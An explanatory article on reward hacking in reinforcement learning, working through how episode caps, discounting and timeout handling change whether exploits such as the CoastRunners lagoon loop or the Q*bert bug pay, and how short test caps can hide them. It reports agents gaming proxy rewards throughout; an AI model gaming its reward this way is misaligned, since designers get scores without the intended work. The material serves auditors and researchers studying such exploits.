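# How episode length, discounting and truncation affect reward hacking in training

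## Episodes, time limits and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a number called a reward that scores what it did, and adjusts so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train simulated robots, game-playing programs and language models. Most such training has a time limit. A simulator may reset after a thousand steps, or a language model's answer may stop at a fixed number of tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. Training often also gives later rewards less weight than earlier ones. The time limit and this weighting can both affect reward hacking, in which a program earns high rewards without doing what its designers wanted.

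### Agents, rewards and episodes

Sutton and Barto's textbook sets out the standard vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. The learner is the *agent*, and everything outside it is the *environment*. At each time step, the agent receives a description of the environment's *state* and picks an *action*. One step later, it receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the environment enters a new state. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

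Many tasks break naturally into *episodes*, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze, and the environment resets after each one. Other tasks, such as running a chemical plant, have no natural end. A *rollout* is one sampled run of the policy.

What counts as a step varies between training setups, so a limit of "100 steps" means little without a definition of a step. A step might be a fraction of a second for a robot, and for a language model it might be one token or a whole turn in which the model writes something and gets a response. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of reward hacking, used coding episodes of only two steps, one for writing tests and one for writing the program that has to pass them.

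### The gap between the reward and the goal

The textbook chapter advises designers to reward the result they want and leave the method to the agent. A chess program that earned points for taking pieces might learn to take pieces and lose the game. In this example, the points are the *proxy reward*, the number the training process computes, and winning is the *intended objective*, what the designer wants.

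Farquhar and colleagues define reward hacking as achieving high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. The definition includes "if they understood it" because a designer who sees only the score may be pleased with the result. An *exploit* is a particular strategy for hacking a reward.

The gap between the reward and the intended objective is hard to measure because the objective is usually not written down. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) addresses this with small grid puzzles that each have two scoring functions. The agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the designers intended. In one puzzle, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one for every step, and a box stands in the way. The shorter route pushes the box into a spot from which the agent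 cannot push it back. The performance function deducts 5 points for a box stuck against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. The reward does not include these penalties, so the agent earns more reward by taking the shorter route.

Training a commercial language model rarely involves a second function of this kind. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the usual proxies, which are user ratings for helpful conversation and passing unit tests for working code. A model can score well on these proxies without doing the intended work. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit in which the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful runs as retrieving a known solution rather than working one out.

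### The boat that never finished

The best-known example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Human players try to finish the race quickly, ideally ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race well enough.

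The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored more than a boat could by completing the course, and on average 20% more than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributed this behavior to reward shaping, which gives an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Here the extra reward changed which policy was best.

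The following example uses invented numbers to show how much of that 20% could depend on the length of the race, which OpenAI does not report. Suppose a boat on the course collects 10 points a second and finishes after 100 seconds with 1,000 points. A second boat takes 20 seconds to reach the lagoon, picks up 100 points on the way, and then also collects 10 points a second until the game ends.

| Race stops after | Boat on the course | Boat in the lagoon |
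|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 600 | 500 |
| 130 seconds | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| 300 seconds | 1,000 | 2,900 |

The lagoon boat does the same thing in every row. Its strategy looks like a mistake in the short race, but it scores 20% more than the boat that follows the course in the middle race and nearly three times as much in the long one. The lagoon doesn't give points any faster than the course, so its only advantage is that it still has targets after the course runs out of them.

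Longer episodes do not increase the advantage of every exploit in this way. In a boat race designed by Leike and colleagues, an agent earns the same reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow tile as by driving round the track. Both strategies can keep earning reward indefinitely, so their totals stay roughly equal however long the episode lasts.

### Adding up the reward

Training aims to increase an agent's *return*, which in its simplest form is the sum of its rewards. In an exercise from the textbook chapter, a robot gets one point for escaping a maze and nothing otherwise. Its return is the same whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the reward gives it no incentive to hurry.

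Discounting changes that. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, define the discounted return as the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk according to its delay. If *r*₁ is the next reward, *r*₂ the one after it, and so on, the discounted return is

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* γ is at least 0 and less than 1. With γ = 0.99, an escape on the tenth step is worth 0.91 and an escape on the hundredth is worth 0.37.

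If the episode has a cap of *T* steps and *t* of them have gone, only *T* − *t* rewards remain, and the sum stops at the last of them:

$$G_{\text{capped}} = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-t-1} r_{T-t}$$

A sum of finitely many rewards cannot diverge, so γ can equal 1 in this version, although Pardo and colleagues note that people commonly keep it lower to favour early rewards. Discounting reduces the weight of rewards the further they lie ahead of the agent's current step. The cap leaves rewards at full weight up to a fixed step and removes them after it, so an agent at step 990 of 1,000 has ten rewards left to collect whatever γ is.

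The *effective horizon*, about 1/(1−γ) steps, is a common measure of how quickly discounting shrinks future rewards. It comes from the case of an agent that receives one point at every step forever. That agent's discounted return is exactly 1/(1−γ), which equals 10 undiscounted points when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99.

It would be a mistake to picture a wall at that distance. With γ = 0.9, the first ten steps account for about 65% of the total and everything later for the other 35%. What the yardstick does convey is scale. Delay a reward by 50 steps and it keeps about 60% of its weight at γ = 0.99, but only half of one per cent at γ = 0.9. (The name is not quite standard. *POMRL* (2022) has "effective planning horizon" for the same expression, while *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the shorter name for a different quantity, closer to how far ahead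 a planning algorithm has to search.)

Either the time limit or the discount factor can restrict the return more. Pardo and colleagues trained simulated robots with a cap of 1,000 steps on most tasks and 50 steps on one. With γ = 0.99 and a steady reward of one point a step, the discounted return from the start of an episode would be 100 without a cap. The 1,000-step cap barely lowers it, so the return is limited almost entirely by the discount factor. The 50-step cap lowers it to 39.5.

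The discount factor used in training may also differ from the one used to evaluate the result. Leike and colleagues evaluated their agents without discounting but used discounting in training, which the paper calls an optimisation trick. Such a mismatch can be justified. *POMRL* builds on earlier work on planning with a model estimated from limited data, where a shorter effective horizon can give better results even when the evaluation uses a longer one.

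### Values and endings

The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. One way to estimate it is to run many episodes to the end and average the returns. Another is *bootstrapping*, which adds the reward just received to the discounted value estimate for the next state, *r* + γ*v*(*s′*). Bootstrapping lets an agent learn from each step without waiting for the episode to end, but the designer must decide what value to use for the next state when the episode has stopped.

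The value assigned to what follows an episode's last state depends on why the episode ended. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, part of the documentation for a widely used library of training environments, separates two cases. *Termination* is an ending that is part of the task, as when a walking robot falls over. No reward can follow, so the value of what comes next is zero. *Truncation* is imposed from outside the task, as when a timer stops the same robot in mid-stride. The robot could have kept walking and earned more reward, so its last state still has a value. Pardo and colleagues recommend that training continue to use the estimate of that value, a method they call partial-episode bootstrapping.

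A time limit counts as termination rather than truncation when it is part of the task, such as covering as much ground as possible in 60 seconds. The Farama Foundation adds that the agent then needs the remaining time as an input, because it should act differently from the same position with 50 seconds left than with two. In CoastRunners, crossing the finish line terminates the episode. A boat circling in the lagoon never reaches the line, so its final score depends on the outside limit that stops it.

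### Three things that people call "horizon"

Writing on reward hacking uses "horizon" for several quantities, so readers can easily mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

The *episode cap* is the *T* of the second formula, the largest number of steps or tokens before something cuts the episode off.

The *optimisation horizon* is how far ahead a reward can be and still affect how training reinforces an action. It can be much shorter than the episode. In the two-step coding task of Farquhar and colleagues, the agent writes tests in the first step and is rewarded for passing them in the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses that later reward to reinforce the test-writing too, while their alternative method reinforces the test-writing only with the reward for that step. The episodes have the same two steps under both methods, but the agent gains from writing tests that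 will be easy to pass only under ordinary reinforcement learning. Setting γ to 0 also makes training ignore later rewards when it reinforces an action, and a γ between 0 and 1 gives them less weight.

*Task length* is the amount of work a task needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running set of measurements by the AI testing organisation METR, measures it by how long a human expert takes. A model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. METR stresses that this describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, since agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The runs have separate token and time limits. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of reward hacking in coding agents, uses "task horizon" to mean the number of lines of code in a reference solution.

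A single training run can combine a task length, a cap on the agent's steps and a limit on how many of those steps the reward reinforces. For example, a task that would take a programmer two hours might run under a cap of 200 tool calls, and the reward from the final test might reinforce all of those calls or only the last few. Evidence that agents cheat more on longer tasks is about task length, and does not establish how doubling the cap on the same task would affect cheating.

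### Hiding an exploit and changing what an agent learns

Time limits and discounting can hide how large an exploit is. In the invented race above, a tester who stopped at 60 seconds would have recorded the lagoon as a losing strategy, but by 300 seconds the boat would have tripled the honest score. This is a measurement problem, and a tester who knows how fast an exploit earns reward can largely solve it with arithmetic.

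The same settings may also change which exploits an agent learns in the first place. Rogero points out that training strengthens whatever cheating succeeds during training. If the lagoon yields less reward than the course within the training cap, or is 50 steps away when γ is 0.9, training may never strengthen the circling and might strengthen some quicker trick instead. The arithmetic shows only the incentive. Whether the agent learns the exploit also depends on whether it wanders into the lagoon while exploring, which can only be found out by experiment.

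## Working out what an exploit is worth at a given horizon

A tester can work out the incentive to use an exploit from how long it takes to set up, how much it then pays and what the honest alternative pays. A simpler example than the boat race makes the sums easier to follow. An agent can take an honest route that earns 100 points on step 50 and ends the episode. Or it can enter a loop that earns nothing for 20 steps and then one point on every step until the cap. Once it has entered the loop, it can't finish the task. (If it could leave in time to finish, it would collect both rewards, and looping would pay at any cap with room for the two.)

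Without discounting, the loop earns *T* − 20 points under a cap of *T* steps.

| Cap *T* | Honest route | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 120 | 100 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 980 |

In the top row, the cap of 40 steps gives the agent no time to finish the task, so the loop is its only source of reward. Finishing the task earns more than the loop only at caps from 50 to 119 steps.

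### The break-even cap

Suppose a loop needs *s* steps of set-up and then pays *r* points a step, while the honest route pays *H* points in all. The two are level when *r*(*T* − *s*) = *H*, so the break-even cap is

$$T^* = s + \frac{H}{r}$$

In the example this is 20 + 100/1 = 120. The formula assumes that the honest route can be completed within *T*\* steps. If it takes longer, the loop earns more reward than the honest route at every cap longer than the loop's set-up.

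The ratio *H*/*r* usually affects the break-even cap more than the set-up time does. Doubling the set-up to 40 steps raises the cap to 140, while halving the loop's reward per step raises it to 220.

Both *H* and *r* have to be the rewards that the training algorithm receives, which may differ from the environment's own. Researchers who train agents on Atari games, a standard test, often clip every reward to between −1 and 1. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes the effect on Bowling. Ten strikes in a row lead to a single reward of 300, which clipping cuts to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one by one. In the worked example, clipping would cut the honest reward from 100 to 1 and leave the loop's rewards unchanged. The formula then gives 21 steps, fewer than the honest route needs, and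 the loop earns more than the honest route at every cap above 20.

A designer can also try to make *r* zero, which raises the break-even cap to infinity. *ViStep-RL* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves which progress rewards do this. In its setting, each reward depends on a progress score between 0 and 1, measured before and after the step. Every closed loop earns a total of zero if and only if the reward is *h*(score after) − *h*(score before) for some function *h*. For example, if the score climbs from 0.5 to 0.8 and falls back, a reward equal to the change gives +0.3 and then −0.3, for a total of zero. A reward equal to the current score gives 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 on every lap, and an agent could even earn reward by standing still.

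### The same choice with discounting

Now remove the cap and discount instead. The honest reward arrives on step 50, so at the first step its weight is γ⁴⁹. The loop first pays on step 21, with weight γ²⁰, and a point a step for ever after that is worth 1/(1 − γ) at the moment it begins. The comparison is between

$$100\gamma^{49} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{\gamma^{20}}{1-\gamma}$$

| γ | Effective horizon | Honest route | Loop |
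|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 steps | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 0.96 | 25 steps | 13.5 | 11.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 61.1 | 81.8 |

The honest route is worth more than the loop only when γ lies between about 0.940 and 0.984, which means effective horizons of roughly 17 to 63 steps.

The reason is easier to see from step 21, when the loop starts to give reward. Dividing both values by γ²⁰ leaves 100γ²⁹ for the honest route and 1/(1 − γ) for the loop. At γ = 0.9, discounting over the 29-step wait reduces the honest route's 100 points to 4.7, while the loop is worth 10, mostly from its first few rewards. At 0.96, the honest route is worth 30.6 and the loop 25. At 0.99, the honest route is worth 74.7, but the loop's distant rewards now count for enough to bring its value to 100. A single large reward at a moderate distance therefore wins only at intermediate values of γ, because heavier discounting favours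 the loop's earlier rewards and lighter discounting favours a stream of rewards that never ends.

There may be no such window. In this example, the honest route has its largest relative advantage over the loop at γ = 29/30 (about 0.967), where it is worth 25% more. If finishing the task were worth 80 points instead of 100, the loop would be worth more at every discount factor, although without discounting the honest route would still be worth more at caps from 50 to 99.

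*Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example of a low discount factor leading to a short-sighted choice. An agent trained with ordinary discounting chooses a "printer loop" when γ is below about 0.8027, because the better alternative is worth more only at a higher γ.

The honest route wins under a cap of 100 steps but loses under a discount factor of γ = 0.99. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ that the interaction ends at each step. With γ = 0.99, such an episode would last 100 steps on average. The loop's expected earnings are then 81.8 points, almost the same as the 80 it earns under the fixed cap. The honest route does worse because there is a 39% chance that the episode ends before step 50, in which case the agent gets nothing, while a looping agent would keep whatever it had already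 collected.

Most training has both a cap and a discount, and the loop's value is then

$$\gamma^{20}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-20}}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.99, the break-even cap rises from 120 steps to about 157. With γ = 0.96, the honest route earns more at every cap long enough for the agent to finish, and with γ = 0.9 the loop earns more at every cap above 20. An auditor therefore needs to know both γ and the cap to work out which behaviour training rewards more.

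### Where the best policy stops changing

In the worked example, with no cap and only these two strategies to choose from, the same strategy wins at every discount factor γ above about 0.984. Mathematicians have studied such thresholds since David Blackwell's "Discrete dynamic programming" (1962), which treats the undiscounted problem as the limiting case of discounted ones, according to its abstract on Celebratio. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if it has the highest discounted return at every γ close enough to 1. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the *Blackwell discount factor* as the point above which every policy that is best at a given γ is also Blackwell-optimal. The threshold of about 0.984 is the Blackwell discount factor for the worked example.

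The classical proof that such a point exists starts from the fact that, in a problem with finitely many states and actions, each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Which of the two policies is better can change only at those values. The proof needs to compare only policies that always choose the same action in the same state, and there are finitely many of these, so beyond some γ below 1 their ranking no longer changes. The range of discount factors therefore splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy, as described in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026). The worked example has three segments, with the honest route optimal in the middle one and the loop optimal in the other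 two.

Grand-Clément and Petrik show how to build problems in which the ranking of two policies reverses any number of times, at discount factors chosen beforehand. So an auditor who finds that honest behaviour is worth more than an exploit at both 0.95 and 0.97 can't assume the same at 0.99.

Blackwell optimality is defined on the reward the agent receives, which here is the proxy, so a Blackwell-optimal policy may do badly on the intended objective. In the uncapped example, the Blackwell-optimal policy is the loop. Grand-Clément and Petrik point out that Blackwell-optimal policies also earn the highest average reward per step over an endless run. A loop that gives one point per step forever averages one point per step, while 100 points followed by nothing averages zero. If nothing ever stops the loop, any positive reward per step is enough for it to beat a single honest reward of any size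 once γ is close enough to 1.

When episodes have a maximum length, however, a Blackwell-optimal policy is also optimal without discounting, as Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. In the worked example, that policy follows the honest route if the cap is 100 steps and the loop if it is 200.

They are interested in language models that reason at length before they answer, where discounting the reward for a correct answer makes a shorter correct response worth more than a longer one. They use a small problem to show the danger of setting γ too low. One policy always succeeds but needs three or four steps, while another takes two steps and sometimes fails. If the slower policy is equally likely to take three or four steps and the quicker one succeeds 80% of the time, the quicker one has the higher discounted return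 whenever γ is below about 0.86.

Setting γ above the threshold would avoid these reversals, but the threshold is hard to find. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) describes the critical point in continuing tasks as specific to each problem and impossible to determine in advance. It can also lie extremely close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) review results for problems with *n* states and chance transitions in which the effective horizon at the threshold grows in the order of 2^(*n*/3), doubling with every three states added. Standard methods also need more computing time as the effective horizon grows. In the uncapped example, moreover, every γ above the threshold makes the loop the best policy.

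### Excess reward, reward per step and loss

So far "worth" has meant proxy reward, which is what matters for the agent's incentive. Someone deciding how much an exploit matters may want other numbers. Suppose that finishing the task is worth 100 to the designer, the loop's points are worth nothing, and each rewarded step of the loop does 0.5 of harm. The *excess proxy reward* is what the loop earns beyond the 100 for finishing the task. The *intended loss* is the 100 the designer misses out on plus the harm.

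| Cap *T* | Excess proxy reward | Loop's proxy reward per step | Intended loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | 0.80 | 140 |
| 200 | 80 | 0.90 | 190 |
| 1,000 | 880 | 0.98 | 590 |

Under a cap of 100 steps, the loop is a losing strategy, so an agent trained well on the proxy should avoid it. If the agent loops anyway, through poor training or by accident, the designer still loses 140. When the cap rises from 200 to 1,000 steps, the excess reward grows elevenfold and the loss only about threefold. Without the harm, the excess reward would grow by the same amount, but the loss would stay at 100 at every cap.

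Reward per step can rank strategies in the opposite order from return per episode. The honest route earns two points a step over its 50 steps, while the loop always averages less than one. The loop therefore looks like poor play at every cap on a chart of average reward per step, but above 120 steps it earns more per episode, and training increases return per episode. If the agent could restart the task immediately after finishing and collect that reward too, it would have no reason to loop.

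Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, makes similar distinctions for language models and recommends reporting proxy and true reward separately. Wahi notes that the gap between them changes with the units of the proxy. Likewise, the excess reward and the intended loss in the table can be compared only because both scales count finishing the task as 100. Wahi also describes a large rise in the proxy with no measured loss. A prompt change that imitated a judging model's preferred vocabulary raised the rate at which the judge passed a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same.

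In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured the loss of true reward directly. They generated small decision problems with pairs of true and proxy rewards, then optimised the proxy with increasing strength. They scaled both returns to run from 0 to 1 and recorded how far the true return had fallen from its peak by the end of optimisation. It fell in 19.3% of the experiments, and the drop was smaller for short-sighted agents. A rise in the proxy is therefore weak evidence of harm unless the true return is also measured.

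### How exploits grow with the cap

The loop in the example is a *linear* exploit because, after its set-up, every extra step adds the same reward. A *one-off* exploit gives a fixed reward once. A *compounding* exploit increases its own later rewards, as when an agent in a trading game uses a bug to gain money and reinvests it. An exploit with a *delayed set-up* gives no reward until the agent has completed a long preparation, after which it may grow in any of these ways. The table compares invented examples with an honest route that earns 100 at every cap shown.

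| Exploit | *T* = 50 | *T* = 100 | *T* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off: 120 points on step 30 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Linear: 1 point a step after 20 steps | 30 | 80 | 180 |
| Compounding: as above, but each payment is 5% larger than the last | 66 | 971 | about 130,000 |
| Delayed set-up: 5 points a step after 150 steps | 0 | 0 | 250 |

A tester who capped episodes at 50 steps would flag only the one-off exploit. The linear and compounding exploits would look like inferior play, and the exploit with the delayed set-up would look like doing nothing.

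Episode caps hide one-off exploits the least, because a cap that leaves time for the intended route usually leaves time for a shortcut too. In the box puzzle of Leike and colleagues, for example, pushing the box into a corner saves the same few steps whether the cap is 50 steps or 5,000. But the best time to claim a one-off reward can depend on the cap. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* describes an agent that can claim a single reward of (*k* − 1)/*k* on step *k*. Waiting always raises the reward a little, so without discounting the best choice is to claim it on the last step allowed, and if there is no last step, the agent waits for ever and gets nothing.

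Linear loops are common in Atari games. Toromanoff and colleagues found that an agent playing Bank Heist had learned to collect the same bonus, which reappears when the level changes, over and over until the game timed out. They saw very similar behaviour in four other games. When an agent never dies, as in Atlantis, its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed.

Discounting limits the uncapped value of a linear exploit to *r*/(1 − γ), but it may not limit the value of a compounding one. If the reward grows by 5% a step, the discounted total has no upper limit once γ reaches 1/1.05, or about 0.952, so the honest route would lose its advantage at γ = 0.96. In practice, something such as a maximum score or the cap itself would stop the growth, and the exploit's value would then depend almost entirely on where that limit lay.

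The clearest real case of a delayed set-up is a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the game with evolution strategies, a method that tries random variations of a whole policy and combines the ones that score best. One policy learned to complete the first level in a particular sequence that stopped the game from moving on to the next level. The platforms blinked and the agent gained close to a million points within the limit of 25,000 steps. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, gives the previous record as around 24,000 and notes that the exploit could seemingly continue indefinitely. The agent's score therefore depended largely on the step limit. If the limit had ended the episode before the first level was complete, the same policy would have shown no sign of the bug.

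No finite cap on episode length can reveal every exploit, because an exploit can always require a longer set-up than the cap allows. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* makes the general point that for every effective horizon, there is a task that needs a larger one. However, a tester can work out how large an exploit of a given kind would have to be to matter at the caps in use.

### Exploits that pay and go undiscovered

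An agent has to come across an exploit before it can learn it, as with the lagoon in the boat race. Wahi distinguishes the policies that a method could represent from those that a particular optimiser discovers, and results on Q\*bert illustrate the difference. Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran their method on the game three times with the same settings and five hours of training. The final policies averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137 points, which suggests that only the first had learned the million-point bug. Even that policy scored low in 22 of its 30 evaluation runs.

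Agents also learn loops that earn less reward than playing normally. In Bank Heist, repeating a bonus led to a poor score, so an agent that maximised its reward would have moved on and kept playing. Toromanoff and colleagues describe an agent that found the loop quickly and then spent the rest of its training there. Calculating what an exploit is worth can therefore lead us to expect exploits that training doesn't produce and to miss ones that it does.

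The cap on episode length affects whether an agent discovers an exploit as well as what the exploit is worth. If each of the 20 set-up steps in the worked example requires one particular action out of two, an agent acting at random would complete the set-up about once in a million attempts. A 1,000-step cap allows 50 attempts per episode and a 100-step cap allows five, but ten short episodes take as many steps as one long one and allow the same 50 attempts. A longer cap may therefore not help the agent find this loop. It is necessary for finding the exploit with a 150-step set-up, because a 100-step episode always ends before that exploit's first reward.

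After the agent has found a reward by chance, training still has to reinforce the actions that led to it, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Discounting reduces the credit that earlier actions receive. If an exploit first yields reward on step 151, the first action of the set-up receives 22% of the credit at γ = 0.99 and about one part in seven million at γ = 0.9. Evolution strategies avoid this by scoring the complete episode, and Chrabaszcz and colleagues list long-term foresight as an advantage of these strategies over methods that discount.

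A low γ chosen to keep an agent from learning an exploit that takes many steps may also keep it from learning legitimate solutions that take many steps. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tried different discount factors on the reward for correct answers while training a language model to reason. With a lower γ, the model switched between approaches more often and quickly gave up on those that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. The paper suggests that this happened because only the tokens shortly before the correct answer received much reward, so training undervalued the intermediate steps towards it.

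With a longer horizon, the return that follows an action includes more rewards that the action did not cause, so it is a noisier measure of whether the action was good. A longer horizon can therefore make an exploit more valuable and yet slower to learn. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention controlling this kind of variance in returns as one reason to use a discount factor.

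## Treating a timeout as an ending or as an interruption

The sums for capped episodes above leave out any reward after the last step. That is right when the time limit is part of the task. But many limits exist only to make training practical. They stop an agent from wandering in circles forever, and frequent resets give it more varied experience. With these limits, the designer has to decide whether training should count the reward the agent would have earned after the cutoff.

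*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the Farama Foundation's library of training environments, gives the example of a car that has to complete a fixed number of laps. The best strategy depends on how the finish is treated, even if the track and the rewards stay the same. If the finish terminates the episode, the car should drive for exactly that many laps, and it doesn't matter if it is going so fast that it would crash just past the line. If the finish is a truncation, the car should drive as though the race would go on, which is safer but earns less reward within the set laps.

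### The two update targets

When an agent bootstraps, each step gives its value estimate a *target* to move towards. Pardo and colleagues set out one target for each kind of limit. If the limit belongs to the task, the target after receiving reward *r* and reaching state *s′* is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including a timeout} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s', T-t-1) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

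The second quantity in the brackets is the number of steps remaining, which is why the agent needs a clock. If the limit only serves training, the target is

$$y = \begin{cases} r & \text{at a termination} \\ r + \gamma\, v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a timeout} \end{cases}$$

This second rule is called partial-episode bootstrapping. The agent doesn't need to observe the time, because the task it is learning has no deadline. Over a whole episode, the rule calculates a state's value as the sum of the discounted rewards up to the cap, plus the discounted value of the state in which the episode stopped.

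A common mistake is to use *r* alone at every ending, as in the first rule, but give the agent no clock, as in the second.

### How the mistake gets into code

Gymnasium grew out of an older OpenAI library called Gym, which for years returned a single flag, `done`, whenever an episode ended for any reason. The Farama Foundation prints the faulty line that often resulted:

`vf_target = rew + gamma * (1 - done) * vf_next_state`

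When `done` equals 1, this line multiplies the next state's value by zero, whether the robot fell over or the timer ran out. The correct line uses `terminated` instead of `done`.

Gym recorded which endings were timeouts, but in a separate field that many programmers didn't know about. In July 2022 the Farama Foundation checked the top four Google results for "DQN tutorial" (DQN is an algorithm that learns the value of each action) and found that only one handled timeouts correctly. Version 0.26 of Gym therefore replaced the single `done` flag with two, `terminated` and `truncated`. The developers had considered a version of `done` that would also show whether the episode had timed out. They rejected it because old programs would have kept running with the error, and nothing would have prompted anyone to fix them.

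Programmers can still merge the flags. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* offers `done = terminated or truncated` as a simple migration that works in many cases, but recommends handling the flags separately. The merged flag is fine for deciding when to reset the environment, but using it in the update target reintroduces the old error.

Even with the right flag, a program can bootstrap from the wrong state. Training usually runs many copies of an environment at once and resets each one automatically. *Deep Dive* (Towers, 2025) describes a mode in which the observation returned with an episode's last step is already the first observation of the next episode, so the program has to fetch the true final observation from another field. A program that doesn't do this will use the value of the new episode's first state instead of the value of the interrupted state.

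In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) describe another problem, which they met when training legged robots with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. If the interrupted state's value is calculated only once, at the timeout, it goes out of date as the policy and the *critic*, the network that estimates values, change. They instead stored the final observation and recalculated its value at every reuse. Together with three other changes, this made soft actor-critic perform as well as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual algorithm for such robots.

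A batch of training data can also end mid-episode. Sabatini and colleagues collected only 24 steps from each simulated robot before each round of updates. *rl-triton* (2026), a set of routines for this kind of calculation, handles the edge of a batch separately from termination and truncation. Training needs a value for what comes next at the edge of a batch, just as it does after a timeout. After a timeout, though, the next entry in the data belongs to a different episode, whose rewards the program must leave out of the calculation.

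### Why the estimates become averages

An agent that doesn't observe the time remaining can't tell a state with 90 steps left from the same state with one step left. Pardo and colleagues call this *state aliasing*. If timeouts count as endings, most updates for that state have the target *r* + γ*v*(*s′*), but any update at a timeout has the target *r*. The value estimate settles between the two, depending on how often each occurs.

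Pardo and colleagues' Two-Goal Gridworld is small enough to show the effect exactly. The agent starts in a random cell of a grid with a goal worth 50 points in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. It loses one point for each move but none for staying put, and the episode stops after three steps. They trained three agents with γ = 0.99 using Q-learning, which here keeps a table of the value of every action in every cell.

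From a cell that isn't next to a goal, one update in three comes at the timeout. The agent without a clock therefore learns a value of

$$v(s) = \tfrac{2}{3}\bigl(-1 + \gamma \max v(s')\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1)$$

where the maximum is over neighbouring cells. The table applies this formula to cells at different distances from the larger goal, and compares the results with the values from partial-episode bootstrapping.

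| Moves to the 50-point goal | Timeout as an ending, no clock | Timeout bootstrapped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 31.3 | 47.5 |
| 3 | 19.7 | 46.0 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 44.6 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 43.1 |

Losing the future value in a third of the updates has the same effect as lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.66, which cuts the effective horizon from 100 steps to about three. Suppose the agent is next to the smaller goal, where it can get 19 points immediately, and five moves from the larger one. Lowering the discount factor reduces the larger goal's discounted value from 43.1 points to 6.9, so the smaller goal becomes the better choice.

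The policies Pardo and colleagues report fit these numbers. The agent without a clock always heads for the nearest goal, even when it can't get there in time. The agent that bootstraps at timeouts always heads for the larger goal, which is the best policy if there is no deadline. A third agent with a clock, which treated timeouts as endings, goes to the nearest goal if there is time and otherwise stays put, which is the best policy for a three-step game. The averaged estimates are wrong for both tasks. When the agent without a clock is two moves from the larger goal with one step left, its best choice in the three-step game is to stay and score zero, but the estimate of 31.3 leads it to make a useless move and take a penalty.

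The average also shifts as the agent's behaviour changes. One in every *T* updates for the starting state comes at the timeout if the agent stays there for a whole episode, and none do if it always leaves at once. On a task of balancing a pole for up to 1,000 steps, an agent with a clock learned that its expected return falls as the limit approaches, while an agent without one learned a single constant value.

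Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons why agents without clocks often do well anyway. The agents may rarely reach the time limit, their observations may partly reveal the time, they may seldom meet the same state at different times, or a low discount factor may reduce the conflict. Fewer of these reasons apply to an agent in a reward loop, because it keeps returning to the same states until the time limit ends the episode.

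### Training on short episodes

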